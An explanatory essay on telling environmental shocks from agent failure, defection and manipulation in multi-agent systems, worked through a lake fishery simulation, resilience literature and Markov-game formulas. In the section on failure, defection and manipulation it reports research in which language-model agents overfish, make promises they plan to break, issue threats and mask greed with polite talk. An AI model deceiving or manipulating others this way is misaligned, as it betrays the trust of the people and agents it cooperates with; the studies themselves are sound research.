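# External and internal disturbances in multi-agent systems

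## Agents, environments and disturbances

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in a shared environment to reach their goals. The decision-makers can be programs, robots or people: a fleet of robots fetching goods in a warehouse, traders in an electronic market, fishers on one lake. The surroundings of such a group may change, or one of its own members may break down, cheat or mislead the rest. Any event or lasting change that pushes a system away from its normal operation is a disturbance. An external disturbance originates outside the boundary that an analyst draws around the system, usually in the environment, and a sudden one is an environmental shock. An internal disturbance originates in the behaviour of agents inside the boundary. (Engineers, resilience researchers and machine-learning researchers put that boundary in different places, so an event can be external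 in one field and internal in another.)

External and internal disturbances can look alike in the data yet need different remedies. The example of a small fishery shows why and illustrates each of the basic terms.

### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) describes such a fishery, built as part of GovSim, a simulation in which language models play the fishers. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. The figures then become public and the fishers talk. The remaining stock doubles by the end of the month, up to 100 tons, but if it falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Starting with a full lake, five fishers can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100.

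Each fisher is an agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of its environment and chooses actions to influence that state in pursuit of a goal. The environment is everything the agents act on that is not itself an agent in the system, here the water, the fish, their breeding rate and the weather. It also determines what each agent can do and see. Agents often see only part of the environment. On a real lake, a fisher knows exactly how much he has caught but can only estimate the stock.

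A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed. "Take a tenth of whatever the lake holds" is a policy, and so is "take 10 tons until somebody takes more, then take 15". A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, here the tons it lands each month. Textbooks disagree on whether the reward belongs to the agent or the environment. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the agent receives it from the environment, while *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) depicts an agent that computes its reward internally by comparing its state with its goal.

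Reinforcement learning produces a learned policy by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives a reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so a fisher who empties the lake in the first month has learned badly, even though no other choice would bring more reward that month. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together, and each agent's reward for a given catch depends on what the others do. The standard formal model of this is a Markov game. The language models in GovSim relied on their general training and a written description of the rules instead of being trained on the fishery by trial and error.

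The fishery is also a social dilemma, a situation in which what benefits each agent separately harms the group. Suppose each of the five fishers takes 10 tons and one considers taking an eleventh. Left in the water, that ton would become two tons by next month. If the five share that loss equally, his part of it is 0.4 tons, while he keeps the whole extra ton, so he gains by taking it. If all five reason the same way, each gains one ton now and loses two next month. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) describes this as a contest between individual and collective rationality, and adds that users of a common resource find it difficult to exclude one another from it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) recounts that abstract game-theoretic models predict the tragedy of the commons, in which self-interested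 users of a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system generally fail to find an outcome that is good for all of them.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) points out that cooperation in real dilemmas extends over time, so cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single actions. One large catch, for example, does not make a fisher uncooperative. If he lands 14 tons in May and 6 in June because he has swapped quotas with a neighbour, he is cooperating in both months.

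### A drought and a greedy partner

If a drought kills 40 of the 100 tons of fish at the start of a month, 60 tons remain. The fishers can then take at most 30 tons, or 6 each, without shrinking the stock further.

Now suppose the same lake has no drought, but one fisher lands 30 tons while the other four keep to 10 each. Together they take 70 tons, leaving 30, and the next month the lake holds 60 tons. The five can again safely take at most 6 tons each, compared with 10 in a reference run, which is a run of the same system without the disturbance. Someone who knew only the size of the stock and the safe catch could not tell whether the drought or the fisher had reduced them.

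After the drought, the lake can recover if everyone fishes less. If each of the five fishers takes 2 tons for one month, 50 tons remain, the lake is full again a month later, and they can go back to 10 tons each. Nobody has done anything wrong, but a catch of 10 tons, harmless before the drought, is now overfishing, so everybody has to change at about the same time. Piatti and colleagues list this case among the experiments they would like to see, since a stock that suddenly shrinks or breeds at a different rate forces agents to adjust their norms quickly and together.

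The same restraint does little against the greedy partner. Suppose he goes on taking 30 tons a month while the other four stop fishing. He takes 30 of the 60 tons, the remaining 30 double, and the stock is back at 60, so it has not grown even though four people have given up their whole income. If they cut back to 2 tons each instead, the stock falls to 44 tons, then to 12, and then he takes what is left. The remedy has to act on the one agent, by repairing it if it is broken, persuading or sanctioning it if it is not, or keeping it away from the resource.

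Both kinds of response have turned up in experiments. In one GovSim run Piatti and colleagues added a profit-seeking newcomer to four settled fishers, and after a large first catch the newcomer came down to the others' level in the course of the monthly discussions. When Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, put an overharvesting program into groups of people picking apples from shared trees, the people who could talk to each other possibly restricted the program's access. (This is the authors' guess from a slightly less equal distribution of apples, not something they measured.)

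The wrong remedy can be worse than none. If the fishers mistake the drought for theft, expel an innocent colleague and keep catching 10 tons each, the remaining four take 40 of the lake's 60 tons of fish. The stock grows back to 40 tons, and they empty the lake the following month.

### Failure, defection and manipulation

Calling the fisher who lands 30 tons "greedy" in the example above assumes that he does so for his own gain, but his scale may be jammed. Internal disturbances can be classified by whether the agent's actions serve an aim of its own and whether the harm passes through the other agents.

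| What the agent does | Serves its own aim? | Works through the others? | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lands 30 tons because its scale has jammed at 10 | No | No | Agent failure |
| Reports 100 tons in a lake of 60 because its sonar is broken | No | Yes | Agent failure |
| Lands 30 tons because fish are fetching a good price | Yes | No | Defection |
| Reports that the fish are diseased, so that the others stay ashore | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |

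An agent failure occurs when an agent stops, acts at random or sends wrong information without doing so for a purpose. An agent defects when it serves its own interest at the group's expense, and manipulates when it changes what others believe or do to serve its own aim. The fisher with the broken sonar and the fisher who invents a disease both give the others false reports, and the others may react to either in good faith. Replacing the sonar ends the false stock figures but doesn't stop the liar, who can also change his story once the others start checking it.

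Defection and manipulation often occur together. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uncooperative behaviour of language-model agents into six types. Greedy exploitation, taking more than a fair share, is defection as the table defines it. Strategic deception, making non-binding promises that the agent plans to break, is manipulation. So is a threat that pushes others into giving up their share, even if it contains nothing false. But the greedy agent in the paper often hides its overfishing behind polite, cooperative language, which is itself an attempt to influence what the others believe. It is sensible to classify such a case by the behaviour that causes most of the harm. If the fish vanish because the agent took them, the main problem is defection, and the politeness mostly delays its discovery.

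An agent's aim is harder to establish. Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid pushing the models towards either greed or cooperation, and most groups still ruined their resource. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models tested, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Some of this overuse may have been miscalculation rather than defection. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. When each agent's memory included one added sentence stating the total catch above which the stock would shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

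Much of the overfishing was probably miscalculation, because a line of arithmetic should have changed little if greed had driven it. Miscalculation is closer to failure than to defection, and better information can repair it. The experiment does not settle the matter, since the line may also have reminded the agents of their common interest. The miscalculation is also not a fixed trait of language models. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' later experiments, cooperative groups running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini kept their resource for all twelve rounds.

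### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how much performance a system keeps while an external or internal disturbance is acting. Resilience is how well its performance recovers afterwards.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference between robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. On an ordinary day, a robust grid runs steadily despite noisy sensors, voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out a large part of the city. In that case, robustness is the share of normal performance the grid retains, and resilience is its capacity to stabilise again and resume operation. Resilience also applies to mild disturbances, since they too can lower performance for a while.

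They measure robustness and resilience separately. For robustness, they keep the disturbance on while the agents work and add up the reward the agents collect, averaged over an uncertainty set, the range of altered conditions a policy should withstand. For resilience, they start a run in the state the disturbance has left behind, switch the disturbance off, and add up the reward from there.

A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover from many unusual starting positions but fail under persistent noise, because small errors repeatedly distort their choice of action. They also describe policies that work reliably under constant noise but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they rarely encountered such states in training.

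The fishery shows the same thing with two fishing rules. Under one rule the group always takes half of the stock, and under the other it always leaves 50 tons in the lake and takes the rest. On a full lake both rules give 50 tons a month, so their results in a reference run are identical. Then a drought leaves 60 tons. The half-rule group lands 30 tons that month and the other group only 10, so the half rule is more robust when measured by the drought month's catch. But the half-rule group leaves 30 tons, which double to 60, and it lands 30 tons every month from then on. The other group is back at 50 tons the next month, draws level in total catch by the end of that month, and stays ahead afterwards. Piatti and colleagues count half the stock as the sustainable limit, the most that agents can extract without reducing next month's stock, so a group that fishes at this limit every month does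 no further damage but never recovers from the drought.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Li and colleagues complain that papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning often treat robustness and resilience as interchangeable. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), which covers teams of robots, separates them by what happens to the system's structure. A robust team withstands adverse conditions without changing its structure, while a resilient one reorganises, adapts or grows in response to a shock that its designers did not model. By that standard, neither fishing rule shows resilience, because the fishers fixed both in advance. A group would show resilience if it met after the drought and redivided the work on the lake.

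*Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) counts robustness as one part of resilience, along with redundancy and resourcefulness. The apple-picking study by Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues also defines resilience broadly, to include anticipating a disturbance, resisting it, recovering from it and transforming in response.

These choices affect how a published resilience score should be interpreted. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) computes a score that combines the period in which performance declines with the period in which it recovers. A group can raise this score by losing little performance or by recovering well, but only the recovery would count as resilience under Li and colleagues' definitions.

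## Where different fields draw the line between inside and outside

In the fishery example, the fishers are the agents and the fish belong to the environment. An ecologist may draw the boundary around the fish instead. *A modeler's guide to studying the resilience of social-technical-environmental systems* (Tamberg, Heitzig and Donges, 2021) discusses a model that contains only the fish population and treats the fishery as an external factor. In such a model, a greedy fisher is an external disturbance and a crash caused by overcrowding among the fish is an internal one. Both labels are reversed when the fishers are the agents.

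The guide is a checklist for modellers. The modeller first defines the system, its parts and its boundary, and then the adverse influence that the system should withstand. This includes deciding whether the influence comes from the system or its environment, whether it is a passing shock, a constant pressure or a permanent shift, and whether it alters the system's structure, a parameter or only its current state. Tamberg and colleagues add that modellers often need to move the boundary when their research interest changes. A claim that a system is resilient to internal disturbances is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the modeller drew the boundary.

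### Fish and fishers inside one boundary

*A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) places both fish and fishers inside the system. Its social-ecological system has four components: a resource, the people who use it, the people who provide public infrastructure for it, and the infrastructure itself, which includes rules as well as dikes and canals. External disturbances include floods, earthquakes and climate change, which affect the resource and the infrastructure, and population growth, inflation and political upheaval, which affect the users and the providers. Internal disturbances are "rapid reorganization of the ecological or social system induced by the subsystems".

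This wording includes some events that involve no misbehaviour and excludes some misbehaviour. If a fish stock suddenly shifts to a much lower level through its own dynamics, that is an internal disturbance, even though no agent has done anything. A fisher who takes slightly too much every month for ten years causes no rapid reorganisation until the stock collapses. Anderies and colleagues discuss the temptation to overharvest as a strategic interaction among users, separately from their two types of disturbance. Much of what multi-agent researchers study as defection is, in this framework, an interaction within the system rather than a disturbance to it.

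The boundary also depends on scale. The Dutch drained and mined peat bogs, mainly in the 17th century, to supply their cities with fuel. Someone studying a single bog would see the miners as outsiders who destroyed it, while someone studying Holland would see a country that used up one of its own resources and ended up with the landscape of polders and dikes that people now take for natural. Anderies and colleagues say that a social-ecological system has collapsed only if both its social and its ecological parts have collapsed. This sets a wide boundary, around a society and all the ecosystems from which it draws goods and services.

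Another way to draw the line is by control, so that only the moves the decision-makers can choose count as inside. *Systems Resilience* (Schwind, Okimoto and colleagues, 2013) models a country of three inhabited islands whose decision-makers choose how to respond to changing costs. It treats a tsunami, a major strike by employees on one island and new norms set by the government as exogenous events, meaning events that come from outside the model's decisions. A boundary around the population would put the strikers inside, since they live in the country and act on purpose.

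Calling both strikes and tsunamis "exogenous" is convenient for a planner, who can't directly control either. But a strike, unlike a tsunami, may be a reaction to the plan. The mathematics can represent such reactions, because the possible next states depend on the planner's move. However, a planner who takes the word "exogenous" literally may prepare for strikes and overlook the wage cut that provokes them.

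### Eight questions about a computing fault

Engineers of dependable computers define the boundary most explicitly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as any entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the system and its environment. Each component is itself a system, down to the parts whose internal structure no longer interests the analyst.

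Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people often mix up in everyday speech. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. They classify faults by eight questions, one of which is whether the fault lies inside or outside the system boundary. With two possible answers to each question, there are 256 combinations, but they find only 31 that are likely to occur, partly because some questions don't apply to some faults. For example, it makes no sense to ask about the intent behind a fault caused by a cosmic ray.

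Their examples include an exploit, which is software that uses a flaw in a system to let an intruder in. The flaw might be an unchecked buffer, a region of memory that the program writes to without testing whether the data fit.

| Question about the fault | Running the exploit | The flaw it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it arise in development or in use? | Use | Development |
| Is it internal or external? | External | Internal |
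| Is it natural or human-made? | Human-made | Human-made |
| Does it affect hardware or software? | Software | Software |
| Is the objective malicious? | Yes | No |
| Is it deliberate? | Does not apply | No |
| Is it an accident or incompetence? | Does not apply | Left open |
| Is it permanent or transient? | Left open | Permanent |

Both columns describe the same break-in. An external fault usually does harm only when an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to radiation that disrupts a computer because the computer lacks shielding. In the lake example, the drought is the external fault, and the vulnerability is the habit of landing 10 tons each regardless of the fish stock. The collapse required both faults, so it isn't useful to ask whether it was internal or external.

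Whether a fault is internal or external is a separate question from its cause or motive. Natural faults can arise inside the system, as when components wear out, or enter from outside, as power surges do. Malicious faults can also be internal or external. A developer can plant a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, inside the system before it runs, and an intruder can attack it from outside later.

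Their boundary sometimes depends on a person's authority rather than physical location, though. A system operator who exceeds his rights commits an external fault even if he sits at the console, and corrupt insiders appear in the same list of intruders as hackers and hostile governments.

A single failure can also be internal to one system and external to another, so an analyst has to name the system. When a component stops serving its neighbour correctly, the neighbour suffers an external fault, while the system that contains them both suffers an internal one. For example, a fisher with a broken sonar is an external problem for each colleague who relies on his figures and an internal problem for the fleet.

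The word "robust" can mislead readers who move between fields. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, so in their terms a fleet that keeps working after one of its own boats breaks down is showing fault tolerance rather than robustness.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

All eight questions assume that there is a fault. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson addresses what she calls system accidents, which arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to a hazard-analysis method built on her work, calls these "component interaction accidents" and distinguishes them from "component failure accidents".

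*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device disabled cars parked on moving ferries, nobody could drive them ashore, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferries had sailed normally, and the anti-theft devices had worked as designed.

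Their account of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars, follows the same pattern. Software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because nobody planned to have the software running by then. The software engineers started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

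The fishery can produce such an accident too. Suppose two crews share the full lake, and each follows the rule "leave 50 tons and take the rest". Either crew alone could fish this way indefinitely. When both fish, each measures 100 tons at the start of the month and catches 50, which empties the lake. No instrument is broken, neither crew is greedy and neither has misled the other, so the accident is not a failure, a defection or a manipulation, the three kinds of internal disturbance. Replacing one crew with a more honest or better-equipped one that follows the same rule would still leave the lake empty.

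The usual protection against broken parts is redundancy, or spare components that take over, but it does little here and can do harm. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They prefer measures such as removing hazards and loosening the ties between components. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. The two crews could do something similar by fishing in alternate months.

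An engineer trained on the eight questions can reply that these accidents did have a fault, in the design. Avižienis and colleagues recognise specification faults, in which a system meets its written requirements but the requirements are wrong, and Leveson and Thomas themselves trace their examples to flawed system designs. The reply is sound for the system as a whole, and it makes the ferry accident internal to a system of ferries and cars. But in these cases the label "internal" doesn't identify any agent, so an investigator can't use it to decide which member to repair, sanction or exclude.

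### Sorting by surprise

Resilience engineering, which studies how organisations and technical systems cope with trouble, puts more weight on whether anyone could have prepared. *From regular threats to unexampled events* (Hollnagel, 2008) presents three categories, which it credits to Westrum. Regular threats happen so often that the system learns a response, as with medication errors that affect a single patient. Irregular threats, such as the emergency on the Apollo 13 Moon mission, are imaginable, but they are too many and too different to prepare a standard response for each, so people have to improvise. Unexampled events exceed the organisation's collective experience and are virtually impossible to imagine beforehand. People then have to organise themselves, work out remedies and watch whether these succeed.

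Hollnagel's examples of unexampled events are the Chernobyl reactor accident, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the subprime mortgage crisis. Chernobyl began with the plant's own staff and design, while the 2001 attackers came from outside the organisations they struck, but Hollnagel puts both events in the same category and recommends the same response. Sorting these events by origin would separate Chernobyl from the attacks and group it with medication errors, for which a hospital can write a procedure.

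Surprise also depends on the observer. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US Homeland Security Secretary said a combination of catastrophes had exceeded the planners' foresight. Hollnagel compares this with a 2002 series in *The Times-Picayune* of New Orleans, which described a direct hit on south Louisiana by a major hurricane as only a matter of time.

In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015) finds that researchers use "resilience" in four senses: rebound from trauma to an equilibrium; a synonym for robustness; graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, which a system shows when surprise challenges the limits of what it can handle; and network architectures that can sustain the ability to adapt to future surprises. None of the four refers to where a disturbance starts. The first two are compatible with listing expected disturbances by origin and protecting against each.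 Such a list is of little help with the other two, because a surprise is by definition not on it.

The choice between the senses has practical consequences. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, written for US military energy planners, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but more expensive and harder to restore after damage. That trade-off is the same whether the cause is external, such as a storm, or internal, such as the utility's own truck hitting the pole.

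Some definitions in this field mention where a disturbance originates but make no use of the distinction. IALA's *Resilience*, a dictionary entry from the international body for marine navigation aids, requires a system to detect and compensate for both external and internal sources of disturbance. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* omits the distinction and defines a resilient system by its ability to adjust before, during or after changes and disturbances. This is reasonable for general preparedness, but repair still requires someone to find out whether to fix a fault inside the system or protect it from something outside.

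### Intent, and what the robots' model contains

The multi-robot survey by Prorok and colleagues also classifies disturbances without regard to origin, by whether they are targeted and whether the robots have a model of them. A targeted disturbance comes from somebody with a goal, so it can change in response to what the robots do. A disturbance is stochastic if the robots' model includes it but its exact course is unknown. For example, the robots may know the average and spread of a sensor's error, but not the next error. A disturbance is out-of-distribution if the model does not capture it at all.

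A crosswind with known statistics comes from the weather, and a wheel that slips at a known rate belongs to a member of the team, but both disturbances are untargeted and stochastic, so a controller can treat both as noise. Human drivers who share the road with automated vehicles count as targeted because they have their own destinations, though they mean the vehicles no harm. The computing scheme has a single question about malice, so it does not separate having a goal from being hostile.

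Prorok and colleagues link methods of protection to whether the robots have a model of the disturbance, not to whether it is targeted. A team can fix its assumptions about a disturbance in advance, revise them during operation, or learn from data afterwards. The drawback of advance preparation is that a team built to withstand five adversaries behaves the same way when there are none. Prorok and colleagues also maintain that advance preparation is unavailable against out-of-distribution disturbances. This is true by definition, because a disturbance that the designers had included in the model would count as stochastic, but it is useful as a warning that planning against listed disturbances will never cover an unlisted one. Roboticists and resilience engineers agree on this point.

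Work on cooperative AI has kept the inside-outside distinction but blurred it. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, report that the resilience literature identifies a disruptive event as something "external, internal, or even an attack". The first two terms describe where the event started, while the third describes whether somebody intended it, so every attack is also either external or internal. Two researchers sorting events into these three categories could easily disagree about whether a bribed team member belongs under "internal" or "attack".

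The mixture also affects measurement. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues characterise a disruptive event by its probability and the size of its impact, and they stress that its timing or magnitude is random. That suits a drought, but an attacker picks the moment when the group is weakest. The chance of an attack therefore depends on the group's own condition, and a fixed probability will understate the danger.

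### Four borderline cases

The example of a newcomer shows why the definition has to include time. Suppose a sixth fisher joins the five on the full lake and, like each of them, lands 10 tons a month. The six take 60 tons, the remaining 40 double, and next month the lake holds 80. They take 60 again, the remaining 20 double, and the lake then holds 40 tons, less than the 60 they have been landing. Anderies and colleagues list population increases among the external disturbances, and the newcomer has not failed, defected or manipulated anyone. As in a drought, the remedy is for everybody to take less. At 80 tons, the six could land about 6.7 tons each per month without shrinking the stock further.

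If the newcomer lands 30 tons instead, his catches are an internal disturbance from the day the others count him as a member. The classification depends on membership at the time of the event, so his arrival is external and his conduct as a member is internal. Experiments that add overharvesting bots to a group introduce both disturbances at once. Separating the damage due to overharvesting from the damage due to an extra member requires a comparison with a newcomer who behaves like everybody else.

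A hijacked member of a system can be classed as both an internal and an external disturbance. Suppose an outsider breaks into the software of one fisher's boat and steers it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the break-in is an external fault, and the weakness that allowed it is an internal one. The boat's strange behaviour afterwards is a fault external to each of the other boats but internal to the fleet. These classifications are all correct and useful for deciding what to patch, but they don't help the other fishers predict what the boat will do tonight.

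When an intruder takes control of a fishing boat, the fleet should classify the disturbance by intent. The fisher on board has no aim in what the boat is doing, which resembles agent failure, but the intruder has one and can change tactics when the fleet responds. Comparing this month's figures with last month's would catch a jammed scale, for example, but may not catch an intruder who knows about the check. The fleet should prepare for the intruder's aims and treat the boat as a manipulator until it has shut the intruder out.

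Whether a broken communication link is an internal or external disturbance depends on the system's boundary, provided that someone has specified which equipment lies inside it. Avižienis and colleagues place communication links in the infrastructure of a system's environment, next to power and cooling, but they also count interconnection as part of the system's own state. Both classifications can be right, because some links are services that a system receives and others connect its components. Prorok and colleagues treat communication as one of a robot's four basic capabilities, along with sensing, computation and actuation, which puts at least the transmitter inside the robot.

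On the lake, a dead radio in one boat is an agent failure, and a hill that blocks the signal is part of the environment. Another boat waiting for a message receives nothing in either case. The difference is that the fleet can replace the radio but can only work around the hill, with a second channel or a rule for what to do when no message comes. If a jammer blocks the signal on purpose, the question becomes one of intent, as with the hijacker.

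In the computing scheme, a faulty update to a model that all the agents share can be either internal or external. Avižienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a form of development, so a mistake in the new version itself is a development fault, which is internal. A wrong setting that a technician enters while installing the version on a running system is a reconfiguration fault, which they class as external. The two may look identical to the agents, and both look like an environmental shock because all the agents' behaviour changes on the same day.

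This case depends on whether the agents' faults have a common cause. Suppose five fishers each land a tenth of the stock shown on their own sonar. If one sonar reads a fifth too high, its owner lands 12 tons from the full lake, the others land 10 each, and the stock recovers to 96 tons the next month. The fishers can also detect the error by comparing readings. If an update makes all five sonars read a fifth too high, the fishers land 60 tons in total, the stock recovers to only 80 tons the next month, and it keeps falling by a fifth every month. They can't detect this error by comparing readings, because all five sonars agree.

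Avižienis and colleagues make the same point about backup computers. Identical copies protect against hardware faults, assuming the hardware fails independently, but a persistent design fault is present in every copy, so only separately designed versions guard against it. For the fleet, that means keeping at least one sonar of another make, so that an error shared by the other sonars shows up as a disagreement between readings.

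## Writing both kinds of disturbance into one mathematical model

A Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in a shared, changing state, has separate symbols for the environment and the agents' behaviour. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) defines the game by its agents, its states, the actions open to each agent, a transition rule, the rewards and the number of steps. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) also includes private observations and a random starting state.

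The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the n agents choose actions a₁ to aₙ. On the lake, s is the stock and each a is one fisher's catch. The game specifies what follows from every possible combination of catches, and the fishers' policies, which are not part of the game, determine which combination occurs. An external disturbance therefore changes some part of the game, and an internal one changes one or more policies.

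| What changes | On the lake | Example of a disturbance | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transition rule | The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons | Warm water slows breeding | External |
| Rewards | The value of each fisher's catch | The price of fish halves | External |
| Starting state | 100 tons | A drought leaves 60 tons | External |
| Observations | Each fisher's reading of the stock | Murky water blurs every sonar | External |
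| Policies | Each fisher's rule for choosing a catch | One fisher turns greedy | Internal |

*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) builds external disturbances from three basic units: a change to the next-state probabilities for one state and action, a change to the reward for one state and action, and a change of starting state. In its taxi fleet example, a blocked road sets the probability of driving into the next cell to zero. A passenger's change of destination combines two units, a penalty for the old drop-off point and a reward for the new one.

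Keren and colleagues suggest one simple measure of a disturbance's size, the smallest number of units that turns the original game into the disturbed one. They point out that a single unit can still change behaviour dramatically if it turns a reward into a penalty. The measure also does not capture internal disturbances, which they deliberately leave aside. A fisher who starts emptying the lake changes no part of the game, so his disturbance has size zero.

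Li and colleagues model a disturbance to an agent's policy as the mixture (1 − ε)π + επ̂, where the agent follows some other policy π̂ with probability ε and its usual policy π otherwise. The mixture describes an agent failure if π̂ picks actions at random, and an attack if π̂ picks the most damaging actions. In their experiments, ε is 0.1 when the disturbance affects every agent and 0.2 when it affects only one.

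The reward row in the table is hard to classify as external or internal. If the fishers' policies are fixed, halving the price of fish changes their income but not their catches, so the stock develops as before. If the fishers are still learning, the new price also changes their policies, so an external disturbance causes an internal one. If the agent computes its own reward, as in Murphy's account, a changed reward may not be external.

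### What one fisher can see

On a lake with only two fishers, the first chooses a catch *a* and the second chooses a catch *b* at the same time. The first fisher sees the stock before and after, but not *b*.

For each possible b, the lake moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The partner chooses that b with probability π(b | s). Multiplying the two gives the probability that the partner lands b and the lake then moves to s′. Since the fisher doesn't know which b occurred, what he experiences is the total over all of them:

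T(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

So the transitions he sees, T, are the true transitions averaged over his partner's policy. With more than two agents, b stands for the actions of all the others together. Shi and colleagues use the same average as the reference point for their robust version of the game.

The lake's rule P and the partner's policy π affect the fisher only through this sum. If a change in P and a change in π give the same T, his records of stocks and his own catches will not show which change occurred, however long he keeps them.

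T can also change while the lake stays the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return may change because others update their policies, even if the environment and the agent's own policy are fixed. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) observe that the same action in the same observed state may lead to different rewards and next states as the other agents learn. They add that this is not exactly the same problem as an environment that changes by itself. The formula for T doesn't show that difference, because it contains only the partner's current policy and not the reasons for it.

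### The fishery in numbers

Suppose the stock is either high or low, and the fisher himself always fishes moderately. A high stock stays high with probability 0.9 if his partner also fishes moderately and 0.5 if his partner fishes heavily. A partner who is moderate 95 percent of the time gives

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88.

Suppose the partner becomes greedier and is moderate only half the time. The probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Suppose instead that the partner behaves as before, but a lasting drought multiplies both of the lake's probabilities by about 0.795, so that 0.9 becomes 0.716 and 0.5 becomes 0.398. The overall probability is again 0.70. Many combinations of a milder drought and a slightly greedier partner also give 0.70.

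| Partner fishes moderately | Drought multiplies by | Stock stays high with probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of the time | 1 (no drought) | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.795 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Never | 1 | 0.50 |
| Never | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.341 | 0.30 |

More data would help the fisher notice the change but not identify its cause. Over 100 months that begin with a high stock, he should expect the stock to stay high about 88 times before the change and about 70 times after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But he should expect about 70 times whether the cause is the drought or the greedy partner.

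The partner's fishing alone can't explain a fall to 0.30, because it can only produce values between 0.5, if he always fishes heavily, and 0.9, if he never does. The lake must have changed, though the partner may also have started fishing more heavily. If he now fishes heavily every month, the drought must have multiplied the probabilities by 0.6, and if he doesn't, by a smaller number.

The limit applies to the true probability, which the fisher has to estimate. If his partner always fishes heavily and there is no drought, the stock still stays high in three or fewer of ten months about 17 percent of the time. Over 100 months, the chance that it stays high in 30 or fewer is about 4 in 100,000.

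For any change in the partner's policy, some change to the lake would have the same effect, because the lake's rule could take on the new averages, but some changes to the lake have effects that no change in the partner's policy could produce. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proves a related result for a single agent. In its model, an adversary takes over the agent's action with some fixed probability. Preparing for the worst such adversary is equivalent to preparing for the worst case in a particular set of altered transition rules and rewards, so disturbed actions are a special case of a disturbed environment. The algebra is the same when the disturbed actions are a partner's rather than the agent's own.

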